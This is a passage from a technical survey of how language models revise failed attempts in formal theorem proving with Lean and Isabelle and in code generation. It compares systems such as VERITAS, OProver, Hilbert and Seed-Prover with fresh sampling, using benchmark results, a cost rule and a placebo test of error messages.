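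COPRA proved 26.6% of the 244 test theorems in miniF2F, a benchmark drawn from mathematics competitions and similar sources, using at most 60 calls to GPT-4 per theorem. GPT-4 alone proved 13.5% with one attempt at a complete proof, and 16.0% with as many attempts as COPRA had used calls. Without backtracking, COPRA still proved 24.6%, so most of the benefit came from seeing the proof state and the errors.

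*Baldur* (First, Rabe and colleagues, 2023) works with whole proofs in Isabelle, another proof assistant. It trained one model to write a proof from a theorem statement and a second to repair failed proofs. Each training example for the repair model combined a theorem, a failed proof and Isabelle's error message, with the human-written proof as the target. In one example, a failed proof began an induction over a set without handling the possibility that the set is infinite. Isabelle's error message for line 1 was "unable to figure out induct rule". A correct proof names a rule that covers both finite and infinite sets.

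On 6,336 theorems, 16 fresh attempts per theorem proved 34.8%, while eight attempts with one repair each proved 36.3%. The gain is small, but it required no extra compute. The gain disappeared when First and colleagues trained a repair model that didn't see the error messages. They also noticed that their training data mostly taught the model to repair the beginnings of proofs, because Isabelle's message concerns the first error, which is usually in the first few lines.

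### VERITAS: keeping the part that worked

In whole-proof revision, the model rewrites the entire proof, including the steps that were fine. Tactic-by-tactic search keeps those steps but needs a model call for every new one. VERITAS combines the two methods, using general-purpose models with no extra training.

In the first phase of VERITAS, the model writes five complete proofs of a theorem, and Lean checks them. If all five fail, a second phase builds a tree of verified partial proofs, starting with the valid opening steps of the failed attempts. To expand a point in the tree, VERITAS gives the model the theorem, the verified steps, the current goal, and the attempts Lean has already rejected from that point, each with the failing line and Lean's message. The model writes six different ways to finish the proof. VERITAS puts all six into one file so that Lean loads its library only once,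 which made checking 5.9 times faster in a trial on 20 theorems.

The search has to choose between expanding the current state $s$ again and moving on to a later state $s'$ that grew out of it. It compares

$$V(s) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n_s+1)}{1+e_s}} \qquad \text{with} \qquad V(s') + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n_s+1)}{1+n_{s'}}}.$$

Here $V$ is a critic model's estimate of whether the proof can be finished from a state, $n$ counts visits, $e_s$ counts the expansions already made at $s$, and $c$ is 0.7. The square roots favour states that the search has explored little, so a wrong estimate can't keep the search at one state forever.

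Two simpler aids need no model calls. When Lean rejects a step, VERITAS tries a fixed list of automatic tactics in its place. When Lean reports an unknown name, VERITAS searches Mathlib, Lean's main library of formalised mathematics, for similar names. In a proof of Fermat's little theorem, Claude Haiku 5.5 had used a lemma that doesn't exist, `ZMod.natCast_eq_zero_iff_dvd`. The next proof used `ZMod.natCast_eq_zero_iff`, which does exist, and passed.

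Acharya and colleagues logged a complete run on another miniF2F theorem. The task is to prove that if a natural number $n$ is greater than 10 and is both a square, $x^2 = n$, and a cube, $t^3 = n$, then $n$ is at least 64.

All five of Haiku's first attempts followed the same sensible plan. Suppose that $n$ is less than 64. Then $x$ is less than 8 and $t$ is less than 4, which leaves only a few combinations to check. Lean accepted the bound on $x$ but rejected this line:

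```lean
have ht4 : t < 4 := by nlinarith
```

The bound is true, but `nlinarith` couldn't prove it. `nlinarith` extends `linarith` by multiplying known facts together, and it probably failed because it multiplies them in pairs, which is enough for a square but not for a cube. Lean's message identified the line and showed the facts `nlinarith` had been working with, including $t^3 = n$ and the assumption $4 \le t$.

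VERITAS kept the five steps before that line as a verified partial proof. In the first expansion, it gave the model the rejected step and Lean's message, and the model proved the bound another way. If $t$ were at least 4, then $t^3$ would be at least $4^3 = 64$, which contradicts $n < 64$. This holds because cubing preserves order, a fact covered by a Mathlib lemma about powers. The proof then checked the remaining values of $x$ and $t$, for which the only numbers that are both squares and cubes are 0 and 1, and Lean accepted it.

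VERITAS raised the share of theorems proved on the full test set from 71.7% to 86.9% with Haiku and from 61.1% to 82.8% with GPT-6 Luna. Acharya and colleagues also rebuilt three older methods with the same models and first phase. The costs in the table cover only the search after that phase.

| Method | Haiku 5.5 | Search cost | GPT-6 Luna | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five samples | 71.7% | – | 61.1% | – |
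| Proof sketches, no feedback from Lean | 72.5% | $1.87 | 62.7% | $2.69 |
| Whole proofs with written reflections, as in Reflexion | 84.0% | $2.48 | 76.2% | $2.85 |
| One tactic at a time, as in COPRA | 85.7% | $2.32 | 79.1% | $3.47 |
| VERITAS | 86.9% | $0.77 | 82.8% | $1.36 |

With Haiku, the lead over the COPRA-style method is three theorems, which is within noise, so the lower cost is the clearer advantage. The study also did not test what the same search budget would achieve if used for more independent samples. Going from one sample to five added 39 theorems with Haiku, so more sampling would probably have closed part of the gap.

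Some of the gain came from proofs that were almost finished. VERITAS found 10 proofs with Haiku and 17 with Luna by using automatic tactics to repair or complete the rejected first attempts, before calling the model again. A pass/fail check would have discarded these attempts. But switching off the automatic tactics lowered the total by only one theorem with each model, so the models could usually prove the same theorems another way.

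When the rejected attempts and Lean's messages were hidden from the model, the system solved four fewer theorems with Haiku and five fewer with Luna, though the loss with Luna could be chance. These losses are small compared with the 37 and 53 theorems that the second phase adds, but the model could still see the verified steps and the goal that Lean had reported after them. A version with the messages but without the tree of partial proofs solved two fewer theorems with Haiku and two more with Luna. Either kind of information seems to make up for most of what the other provides, though no variant removed both. Continuing past the first expansion mattered more, adding 8 theorems with Haiku and 13 with Luna.

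### OProver: training a model to revise

OProver trains its own model to revise whole proofs, much as RLEF trains one to revise code. As in the general revision loop, the model sees the theorem $x$, its last attempt $y_t$ and Lean's feedback $f_t$. It also sees verified proofs of similar theorems. The input has the same form in training and in use, so the model has already trained on error messages when it attempts a new theorem.

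Ordinary collections of Lean proofs are no use for this kind of training because they contain only finished proofs, so *OProver* records the model's own attempts. From 164,000 runs that needed at least one repair, it extracts 280,000 examples, each pairing this input with the next proof, $y_{t+1}$. The fine-tuning examples come from runs that eventually succeeded, though individual revisions within those runs may have failed. *OProver* discards revisions that change fewer than three tokens, so the model doesn't learn to resubmit nearly the same proof. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, which rewards a round only if Lean accepts the entire proof. *OProver* adds the newly verified proofs to the collection from which later rounds retrieve examples.

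One published run is on a 1986 Putnam problem, which asks for the largest value of $x^3 - 3x$ when $x^4 + 36 \le 13x^2$. The first attempt left the whole inequality to automatic tactics, and `linarith` failed. The revision first derived that $x^2$ lies between 4 and 9, and then treated positive and negative $x$ separately. This proved that the value never exceeds 18, although the proof still had a gap elsewhere. Lean's message showed only which facts were available when the tactic failed, so the model had to work out what was missing.

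A revision can also remove an error without making progress. On a 1963 Putnam problem, Lean reported a type mismatch inside a pointless detour in the proof. The model replaced the detour with `sorry`, a keyword that makes Lean accept a statement without proof and issue a warning. This removed the type error but left the theorem unproved.

To measure the effect of revising, the OProver team tested the model without its later rounds, then without the retrieved proofs as well. The table gives the share of theorems that OProver-8B, the smaller of two models, proved in 32 runs.

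| Benchmark | Full system | First round only | First round, no retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F | 91.8% | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| ProverBench | 56.0% | 50.6% | 49.9% |
| ProofNet (undergraduate textbooks) | 31.9% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| MathOlympiad | 21.7% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| PutnamBench | 9.0% | 5.7% | 4.1% |

*OProver* attributes the drop in the middle column to the loss of compiler feedback. But the reduced system loses the later rounds as well as Lean's messages, so it also generates fewer proofs. It writes 32 proofs in total, while the full system makes 32 runs with several proofs in each. If a run can last eight rounds, for instance, the full system can write up to 256 proofs.

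A separate experiment controls for this by fixing the total budget $B$ and dividing it between $R$ rounds per run and $k$ independent runs, so that $R \cdot k = B$. With medium and large budgets, 16 rounds, the most tested, worked best on four of the five benchmarks. The exception was PutnamBench, where the larger model, OProver-32B, given 256 proofs per theorem, solved 11.3% in 32 runs of eight rounds and 10.7% in 16 runs of 16 rounds. So revising helps this trained model by more than just giving it extra attempts. The experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from Lean's messages, because a model that saw only its failed proof might also improve on it.

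### Splitting a proof into lemmas

Revision works less well when a proof is so long that fixing one part tends to break another. A model can instead write an outline, called a sketch, and leave the details for later. Here is a minimal one, adapted from an example by Davis (2025), in *Gödel's Poetry*:

```lean
theorem main (n : Nat) : P n := by
  have first : Q n := by sorry
  have second : Q n → P n := by sorry
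  exact second first
```

Each `have` line states a lemma, and `sorry` stands in for its proof. When Lean accepts the sketch, it has verified that the two lemmas together imply the theorem. The system can then try to prove each lemma separately, and a failure in one doesn't affect the other.

Lean doesn't check whether the lemmas in a sketch are true or make the problem easier. Davis reprints a GPT-5 sketch for the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Two of its five lemmas are the same trivial statement, and the last is the theorem itself. The other two contain the real idea of the proof, but Lean would have accepted the sketch without them.

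Hilbert, a system that Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Hilbert*, built from existing models, deals with this by using two language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons about the mathematics, and Goedel-Prover-V2, a model specialised for Lean, writes most of the formal proofs. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The Lean specialist tries four complete proofs of the theorem.
2. If they fail, Gemini writes an informal proof and turns it into a sketch, correcting it until Lean accepts it.
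3. The specialist tries four proofs of each lemma.
4. If a lemma resists, Gemini judges whether it is true and correctly stated. If not, the system goes back and changes the sketch.
5. If the lemma seems right, Gemini tries to write a short proof itself, revising it with Lean's error messages. The system gives up on a proof that is still wrong at more than 30 lines, since that suggests the lemma needs splitting.
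6. The system then splits any remaining lemma in the same way, up to five levels deep.

Hilbert proved 99.2% of the miniF2F test theorems, all but two. Splitting to a depth of two was enough for 98.4%. Goedel-Prover-V2 alone proved about 75% with four attempts and 92.2% with 8,192. On PutnamBench, a set of 660 problems from the undergraduate Putnam competition, Hilbert solved 70.0%.

The quality of the sketches seems to account for much of this. When Varambally and colleagues replaced Gemini with the open model gpt-oss-120b, the PutnamBench score fell to 13.3%, about what Goedel-Prover-V2 had scored by correcting its own proofs. Lean and the prover stayed the same, but gpt-oss-120b also judged lemmas and wrote short proofs in Gemini's place, so bad sketches may not explain the whole drop.

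In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) trained models at ByteDance for each part of this process. Their prover submits one lemma at a time rather than a single tactic or a whole proof. The system stores each lemma that Lean accepts, so the model can use it later without writing it out again. The prover can also search Mathlib and run Python, for example to test a claim on small numbers. Reinforcement learning rewarded only complete proofs. During training, the success rate rose while the average number of tool calls per attempt fell from about 15 to 10.

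A separate model writes the sketches. If the prover disproves a lemma, the sketch model has to write a new sketch, because a disproof shows that the lemma is false, which a failed proof attempt does not. If the prover can neither prove nor disprove a lemma, the system splits it again.

The team trained the sketch model with a reward for good outlines that came only partly from Lean. A sketch earned +1 if it had at least three lemmas, Lean accepted its structure, and a language model rated its quality at 0.7 or higher. Otherwise it earned −1. Another model, which proves theorems in ordinary language, tried to refute each lemma, and one false lemma was enough to fail the whole sketch. The team found that this took less computation than disproving lemmas in Lean. So even in a system where Lean checks every finished proof, learned models still judge the plan, which is close to the work of a PRM.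 Their errors do limited harm here because a false lemma they miss wastes computing time but can't end up in an accepted proof.

The prover alone solved 359 of the 660 PutnamBench problems, and the full system with sketches solved 580, or 87.9%. The full system also used far more computing power, about ten days on an Nvidia H20 chip per problem, so sketching doesn't account for all of the difference.

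### Where Lean provers stand in late 2026

MiniF2F no longer separates the best systems. Much of the progress on it came from the models rather than the loops. The COPRA-style method reached about 30% with GPT-4 and 85.7% with Claude Haiku 5.5. On PutnamBench, the approach and the budget still make a large difference. OProver-32B, a model with public weights, solves 11.3% of the problems within 32 runs, while Seed-Prover 1.5 solves 87.9%.

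Seed-Prover 1.5 also solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition within nine hours, and it could not have seen the solutions in training. At the time, *Seed-Prover 1.5* described the system as some distance from helping with open problems at the frontier of mathematics.

Provers do worse on less familiar material. In real Lean projects, a proof may depend on definitions and lemmas in the surrounding files that no model has seen. Liu, Yu and He (2026), in *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving*, tested theorems from seven such projects. With 16 attempts each, a Lean specialist proved 46.7% on average and the general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Flash proved 44.2%. A revision loop that drew on both reached 52.9% with about 14 model calls per theorem. In this loop, a language model compares the latest revision with the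 best proof so far, together with their errors, and keeps the more promising one, whereas OProver automatically continues from the latest revision.

Specialist provers can fail almost completely when Mathlib doesn't cover a field. *LAMP* (Srinivasan and Patawar, 2026) introduces a small Lean library for combinatorics on words, the study of patterns in sequences of symbols, and tests provers on 90 theorems from the field. Existing specialist provers proved between 1.1% and 8.9% of them, and a general-purpose model without special tools proved 58.9%. The LAMP system, which gives such a model the library's source code, a structured guide to its definitions and Lean's error messages, proved 96.7%. An error message can show that a lemma name is wrong, but a model that doesn't know the library also needs a way to find the right one.

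## When is repairing a failed attempt better than starting afresh?

After a failed attempt, a system can use its next model call to repair that attempt or to start afresh. Repair is the better choice when, given the failures so far, it has a higher chance of success per unit of compute than a fresh attempt. Those failures are evidence that the problem is hard, which lowers the estimated chance that another fresh attempt will succeed.

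### The cost rule

Suppose a fresh attempt solves a given problem with probability $\theta$, which varies from problem to problem. For a problem that has already survived $n$ fresh attempts, the next one succeeds with probability

$$s_n = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)^n]}{\mathbb{E}[(1-\theta)^n]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all problems. The factor $(1-\theta)^n$ is the chance of failing $n$ times in a row. It is larger for hard problems, so they count for more as $n$ grows, and $s_n$ falls. If a fresh attempt costs $c_s$, and a repair costs $c_r$ and works with probability $r$, the next call should go to repair when

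$$\frac{r}{c_r} > \frac{s_n}{c_s}.$$

For example, suppose a fresh attempt solves half of the problems 50% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. A repair works 8% of the time but takes 1.5 times as much compute, perhaps because the prompt includes the failed program and its error message. Its success rate is therefore about 5.3% for the compute of one fresh attempt.

| Failures so far | Chance that the problem is an easy one | Chance that a fresh attempt works | Better choice |
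|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 18% | Fresh attempt |
| 2 | 21% | 12% | Fresh attempt |
| 3 | 12% | 7.6% | Fresh attempt |
| 4 | 6% | 5.0% | Repair, narrowly |
| 5 | 3% | 3.6% | Repair |

The same repair method therefore loses at first and wins later, although nothing about it has changed.

This example assumes that the repair chance stays at 8% after every failure, which favors repair. If a repair instead works 20% of the time on easy problems and 2% on hard ones, the average is still about 8% after one failure. After four it is 3.1%, or 2.1% per unit of compute, and repair never becomes better than starting afresh. In the long run only the hard problems are left, so a repair that uses 1.5 times as much compute as a fresh attempt has to work on more than 3% of them to be the better choice. The rule also compares only the next step, so it doesn't count the new draft that a failed fresh attempt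 leaves to repair.

*REPOT* is a system in which a model writes a Python program that prints a plan, and a checker replays the plan to find how much of it is valid. *REPOT* (2026) gives a condition for when one repair of the remaining part beats one fresh retry:

$$q(r-b) > (1-p-q)(b-b').$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the first attempt succeeds, and $q$ is the chance that it fails but leaves a valid beginning. Repairing such an attempt works with probability $r$. A fresh retry works with probability $b$ over all failures, and with probability $b'$ over the failures that left nothing usable. Since $b$ averages over both kinds of failure, the condition reduces to whether repair succeeds more often than a fresh retry on the problems where the first attempt left a valid beginning. Those are probably the easier problems, where a fresh retry would also do well, so a valid beginning alone is not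 enough reason to choose repair.

### Equal budgets for code

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, made an early comparison of repair with independent sampling at equal budgets. Their system wrote several drafts of a program, ran the tests, and had the model explain and repair each failed draft. They counted each draft and each repair as one program, and compared the result with the same number of independent samples.

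On 300 problems from APPS, ten GPT-4 drafts with one repair each (20 programs) had a pass rate 1.05 times that of plain sampling with the same number of programs. With two drafts and ten repairs each (22 programs), the ratio was 0.97. More drafts consistently helped the models that Olausson and colleagues tested, while more repairs per draft seldom helped enough to justify the extra programs. They attribute this to a larger set of drafts being more likely to include one that is nearly right. The overall pattern was the same when they counted tokens instead of programs, which also took the written explanations into account.

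In the same study, GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 28.8% of the time on introductory problems and about 9% on the two harder levels. GPT-3.5's rate fell from 13.7% to 1.5%. So repairs tend to succeed less often on the same problems where fresh attempts fail. Which success rate falls faster depends on the model. As the problems got harder, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gained more from repair relative to fresh attempts, while the weaker Code Llama gained less.

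A better diagnosis can change the balance. Sixteen programmers, most of them graduate students, explained what was wrong with 40 failed GPT-4 programs, and GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. With its own explanations, 33.3% of the repairs passed. With the human ones, 52.6% did. The gap was proportionally largest on competition problems, at 3.7% against 14.7%. GPT-4's explanations were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers. The programs and test results were the same in both conditions, so much of the difficulty lay in working out what the failure meant. (The comparison leaves out the cost of the programmers' time.)

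These models are old, and newer ones repair better. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) gave four open-weight models up to five attempts at each HumanEval problem.

| Model | Five independent samples | One attempt and up to four repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% | 76.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.0% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.9% | 93.3% |

Only the smallest model did better by sampling. The margins are four to six problems out of 164. The repair runs always chose the most likely next token while the sampling runs added randomness, so the comparison changes both the strategy and the way tokens are chosen. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, also found that small models do worse when they see their failed program, because they tend to resubmit something close to it. This disadvantage shrinks as first attempts improve.

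Arimbur also reports that repair used far fewer tokens than sampling (112,000 against 231,000 for Llama 3.3 70B). This probably overstates the difference. The repair loop stopped as soon as a program passed, but the sampling total seems to cover all five samples for every problem, even those the first sample solved. Any system with a test suite could stop early in both cases. A rough calculation from the pass rates suggests that sampling with early stopping would use about 70,000 tokens, fewer than repair.

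### Choosing a draft worth repairing

Olausson and colleagues repaired every failed draft, whereas *Prover Agent* (Baba, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes all its repairs to a single draft. The system writes a proof in ordinary language, has a specialised model turn it into Lean, and repeats this up to 50 times. If Lean rejects every draft, the system revises the one with the fewest errors, using Lean's messages.

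When the system chose from only one or ten drafts, it scored well below sampling alone, even after 100 revisions. But revising the best of 50 drafts beat further sampling, which stopped improving at around 80 attempts. At that point most of the chosen drafts had only one or two errors. Drawing 100 drafts before revising gave almost the same final score as drawing 50, because the quality of the best draft had also stopped improving.

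The gain from revision was still small. On miniF2F, 50 revisions after 50 drafts raised the score from 79.9% to 82.0% with one prover and from 84.4% to 85.7% with another, or by about five and three theorems. The error count is also a crude way to choose a draft because, as Baba and colleagues point out, a single error can conceal a serious mathematical gap. But counting errors requires no extra checking, since Lean has already checked every draft, and the count seems good enough to separate a nearly finished proof from a hopeless one.

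This fits both sides of the cost rule. Choosing a good draft makes a repair more likely to work, and after 50 failures a fresh attempt is much less likely to work than the first one was. In the published results for Goedel-Prover-V2, for example, going from 1,024 to 8,192 attempts per theorem raised the larger model's miniF2F score from 91.8% to 92.2%, a gain of one theorem.

### Repairing single tactics

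A Lean prover that works one tactic at a time must choose at each step between repairing a rejected tactic and sampling a new one. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Fix, Not Just Resample*, built a search with two settings, $K$ and $R$. At each proof state, a small model proposes $K$ tactics. When Lean rejects one, a separate repair model receives the proof state, the tactic and the error message, and proposes a corrected tactic. It can try up to $R$ repairs for each rejected tactic, so the search makes at most $K(1+R)$ attempts per state. With $R=0$, the search only samples.

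Deng and colleagues tested every combination of four values of $K$ and four values of $R$ on 1,990 theorems from the LeanDojo benchmark, with a limit of 600 seconds per theorem. At every $K$, repair increased the number of theorems proved, by 45 to 82. The first repair provided 84–96% of the gain from three, so trying a second repair on the same tactic is seldom worthwhile if the first fails.

The fix rates may explain this. In the run with $K=8$ and $R=1$, Lean rejected 89,634 tactics, and one repair attempt on each turned 6.2% of them into valid steps.

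| Reason for rejection | Rejected tactics | Fixed by one repair |
|---|---|---|
| The tactic made no progress | 10,110 | 14.6% |
| `apply` or `exact` failed | 1,600 | 13.2% |
| `rfl`, which proves that two sides are identical, failed | 8,847 | 11.0% |
| Unknown name | 7,164 | 5.4% |
| Rewrite failed | 16,141 | 4.7% |
| Type mismatch | 17,839 | 1.8% |
| Goals left open, or timeout | 2,391 | 0.8% |

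A precise error message doesn't guarantee an easy repair. Lean's messages describe type mismatches exactly, yet the repair model fixed fewer than one in fifty of these errors, probably because the tactic often relied on the wrong fact, which no small edit can fix. When the error was an unknown name, the model couldn't search the library for the right one.

It is harder to say whether the gain justifies the time. Deng and colleagues note that comparing runs with the same $K$ ignores the extra computation repair uses, and that runs should be compared at similar running times. Their results allow that comparison. The table shows the share of theorems proved and the average time per theorem. The last two columns show the number of theorems gained per second added, first for adding one repair and then for moving to the next larger $K$ without repair.

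| $K$ | No repair | One repair | Gain per second from repair | Gain per second from a larger $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% in 29.7 s | 9.0% in 30.3 s | 63.3 | 10.9 |
| 3 | 20.9% in 54.9 s | 23.8% in 83.9 s | 1.97 | 2.93 |
| 5 | 29.9% in 116.0 s | 33.5% in 191.6 s | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| 8 | 34.8% in 200.5 s | 38.7% in 367.3 s | 0.46 | Not tested |

With $K=5$ and one repair, the search proved 33.5% of the theorems in an average of 191.6 seconds. With $K=8$ and no repair, it proved 34.8%, about 26 more theorems, in an average of 200.5 seconds. By this measure, repair is a better use of time only at $K=1$, where the time estimate is based on a difference of 0.6 seconds.

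Deng and colleagues object to comparing average times because timeouts inflate the averages, including timeouts on theorems that no setting would prove. They also plot the share of theorems proved within each time limit, and one repair helps at almost every limit. For $K=8$, it adds 0.6 points at 100 seconds and 2.8 points at 600 seconds. The exception is a limit of about 50 seconds, where repairs delay some proofs past the deadline.

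The objection to averages is sound, but the margins they report compare each value of $K$ with itself. A search that proposes only five tactics per state can run out of things to try, after which more time is useless to it, and the obvious alternative to repair is to let it propose more tactics. All the runs in the table had the same 600-second limit, and within that limit $K=8$ without repair still proved more than $K=5$ with it. The best result of all did use repair, at $K=8$, but nobody ran $K=12$ or $K=16$ without repair to see whether sampling could match it. So the experiment shows that repair finds proofs that the same search misses. It doesn't show that repair is a better investment than a wider search. (The paper presents repair as a complement to sampling, which the results do support.)

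The repair model is also larger than the model that proposes tactics. It has 4 billion parameters and was trained on Lean repairs. Some of the gain may come from using a stronger model rather than from repair itself, and the study has no run in which the repair model proposes fresh tactics. The same doubt applies to a replication on Lean Workbook, a set of competition-style problems. In that replication, the tactic model had no help finding relevant lemmas, and one repair raised the score on 89 held-out theorems from 19.1% to 30.3%. This relative gain is much larger than the one on LeanDojo, as the cost rule predicts when fresh attempts are weak.

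### When fresh attempts rarely work

Revision is most clearly better than starting afresh on problems that a model almost never solves on the first attempt. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, tested this with AxProverBase, a deliberately simple agent built around a general-purpose model. The model writes a complete Lean proof, the compiler returns its errors, and the model tries again. In the simplest version, the model sees only its last attempt.

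On 100 PutnamBench problems, all the models tested solved about 5% with 20 independent attempts, and further attempts added very little. Adding the feedback loop produced a larger gain than any other part of the agent. Its returns diminished after a while, partly because a model that sees only its last attempt can repeat older mistakes. Letting the model keep short notes on what it had learned produced the next largest gain, and search tools produced a smaller one. With all these parts and up to 50 iterations, Claude Opus 4.5 proved 54.7% of the full benchmark.

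The two figures come from different sets of problems, and the second also reflects the notes, the search tools and a higher limit on reasoning. An iteration also takes more computation than a single attempt because the model has to read its earlier work. But when independent sampling has nearly levelled off at 5%, more samples are unlikely to close a gap of this size.

AxProverBase fills gaps in proofs as well as repairing mistakes. The model can leave `sorry` in place of a difficult step, and the agent then reports what remains to be proved there. A proof with two such gaps would fail as a single attempt, but the loop can use it as an intermediate result. Some of the advantage therefore comes from building the proof in stages.

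The loop also depends on how well the model can act on the errors. Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as Gemini 3 models in the same agent, although their single attempts were about equally successful. In 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed attempts, the first error came from trying to load a library file that Lean couldn't find, compared with 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Requena and colleagues had specified the library version in the prompt, so the Gemini models were wasting iterations on an error that the compiler had already reported.

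Li, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement*, studied a task that is scored rather than passed or failed. Their agents start from a valid proof of a bound on a mathematical constant and try to tighten the bound. Lean checks the deductions, and a separate program certifies the numerical estimates. For Grothendieck's constant, which appears in the analysis of hard optimisation problems, the agents tried to reduce the error term $C_r$. For Korenblum's constant, from complex analysis, they tried to raise a lower bound.

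One experiment compared three ways of using Claude Opus 5, all from the same starting point. The first drew independent samples. The second was a basic loop in which the model had no tools but saw the compiler and evaluator output from its last three steps. The third, the full system, divided the work among a planner, a generator and an evaluator, and the generator could compile and correct its code as it went. Each of the two simpler methods ran until it had used at least as much time and as many output tokens as the full system.

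| Method | $C_r$, starting from 1 (lower is better) | Korenblum bound, starting from 0.35646 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 0.071 | No improvement |
| Basic loop | 0.0040 | 0.35648 |
| Full system | 0.0000025 | 0.35658 |

The logs help explain the order. The evaluator accepted four of the six independent samples for Grothendieck's constant. All four used the same idea and scored between 0.07 and 0.10. More samples would probably have produced that idea again. The basic loop went beyond that idea and even found the full system's most important change to the proof. But its first version failed to compile because of a style rule, and every failed build used up a complete model call of 15 to 45 minutes. The full system could fix such errors immediately, which left it time to add another improvement.

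The exact ratios deserve little weight because each method was run only once. When Li and colleagues restarted the full system five times from a much earlier version of the proof, the best results differed by a factor of more than 500,000. The numerical checks behind these $C_r$ values also weren't fully rigorous. The team knew of the flaw before running the comparison, but had kept no reproducible copy of the corrected versions, so it started from a version that predates the correction. All three methods used the same checks, so the values still compare how well each method searched, but they aren't proved bounds. The loops also gain partly because they can build on accepted improvements, while every independent sample starts from $C_r = 1$. That part of the gain is a good reason to keep earlier work, but it isn't evidence about repairing failures.

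### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compares repair with. *CAPRI* (2026), a system for repairing Isabelle proofs, produced valid repairs in 22 of 36 runs with a single request and in 31 of 36 with an iterative loop. But the loop could make up to three more requests and also received Isabelle's error messages, and *CAPRI* states that the experiment can't separate these effects. Even when a study gives repair and fresh sampling the same budget, the result can depend on whether the budget is measured in attempts, tokens or seconds. Repair looks best when a study counts attempts, because tokens and seconds also reflect the longer prompt a repair usually has and the written explanation or larger model it may use.

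Repair also has more of an advantage when the answer is long. A HumanEval function is only a few lines long, so a fresh attempt takes little compute and is often right. A formal proof can run to dozens of steps, and Lean rejects it if any step is wrong. If each of 50 steps is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole proof is right only 8% of the time, but it contains an average of 2.5 mistakes. A fresh attempt has to get all 50 steps right, whereas a repair can keep the correct ones. This advantage disappears if the overall plan is wrong, because even the correct steps then belong to a proof that can't be finished.

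Training a model to revise, as RLEF and OProver do, also shifts the balance towards repair.

A system doesn't know in advance how likely a repair or a fresh attempt is to solve a new problem, so it has to estimate both chances as it goes. Arimbur describes an earlier method, REx, that does this with Thompson sampling, a standard technique that chooses each option with roughly the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. As repairs to a draft keep failing, the system spends fewer calls on it and turns to other drafts or writes a new one.

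## Does the content of the error message help?

A model that retries after an error gets another chance, sees its failed attempt, and receives facts about the failure, such as an input that produced the wrong output. Its prompt also becomes longer and looks different, which can change its answers regardless of what the added text contains. If the retry succeeds, any of these could be the reason. VERITAS proved only four or five fewer theorems when the model couldn't see rejected attempts or Lean's messages, so it isn't obvious that the facts about the failure matter much.

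### A placebo test on small models

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, separated these ingredients for three code models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, without further training. The problems came from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, versions of HumanEval and MBPP with more tests. The study used 290 problem-model pairs in which the model had already failed eight times.

Under each condition, the model got four more attempts at every pair. A pair counted as solved if at least one of the four programs passed both the public tests and hidden tests that never appeared in a prompt. The error facts listed the inputs and expected outputs of up to six failed public tests. The placebo replaced them with the same number of general reminders about requirements, which named no function, test or task.

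| What the prompt added to the problem | Pairs solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh sampling) | 26 |
| An instruction to write a corrected, different solution | 23 |
| Error facts | 15 |
| Failed program and instruction | 8 |
| Failed program, instruction and placebo | 11 |
| Failed program, instruction and error facts | 26 |

İşcan compared the conditions with an exact McNemar test, which considers only the pairs that exactly one of two conditions solved. Suppose the first condition alone solved $b$ pairs and the second alone solved $c$. If the conditions were equally good, each of these $b+c$ pairs would be like a coin toss, and the chance of the first winning at least $b$ of them would be

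$$p = \sum_{k=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}.$$

| Comparison | Only the first solved | Only the second solved | Net | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sampling against failed program | 25 | 7 | +18 | 0.001 |
| Program with facts against failed program | 21 | 3 | +18 | 0.0001 |
| Program with facts against program with placebo | 22 | 7 | +15 | 0.004 |
| Program with facts against fresh sampling | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.56 |

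The first three differences remain significant after correction for testing three hypotheses. The third is the clearest evidence about content, because both prompts contained the same program, instruction and number of bullet points. The facts did help, but only enough to make up for the harm done by showing the failed program, and fresh sampling with no feedback did just as well.

The totals were equal, but only six pairs were solved under both conditions. Across the two conditions, 46 pairs were solved, but that took eight attempts per pair, and eight fresh samples would also have solved more pairs than four samples would.

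The instruction doesn't seem to have caused the harm. With the instruction alone, the models solved three fewer pairs than with fresh sampling, which is within noise. The remaining possible causes are the failed program itself and the length it adds, since it nearly triples the prompt. İşcan suggests that the models stay too close to the program they are shown, but the experiment didn't measure this. With error facts alone, the models solved 11 fewer pairs than with fresh sampling, which is more surprising because a correct input and output should be useful even without the program. Perhaps almost any extra text distracts models this small.

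### How far the result reaches

İşcan limits the conclusions to small models, short Python functions and problems that a model has already failed repeatedly. The placebo matched the facts in number but not in exact length or vocabulary. The study equalised the number of programs the model wrote but not the amount of text it read, so the tie with fresh sampling took more compute. The effects had first appeared in an earlier run on the same 290 pairs, and the new run generated new programs but didn't test new problems.

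On a separate sample of 60 pairs, fresh sampling and the program with facts each beat the failed program by only one pair, and the placebo beat the real facts by two. That sample is too small to overturn the main result, but it doesn't support the claim that the content of the error message helps.

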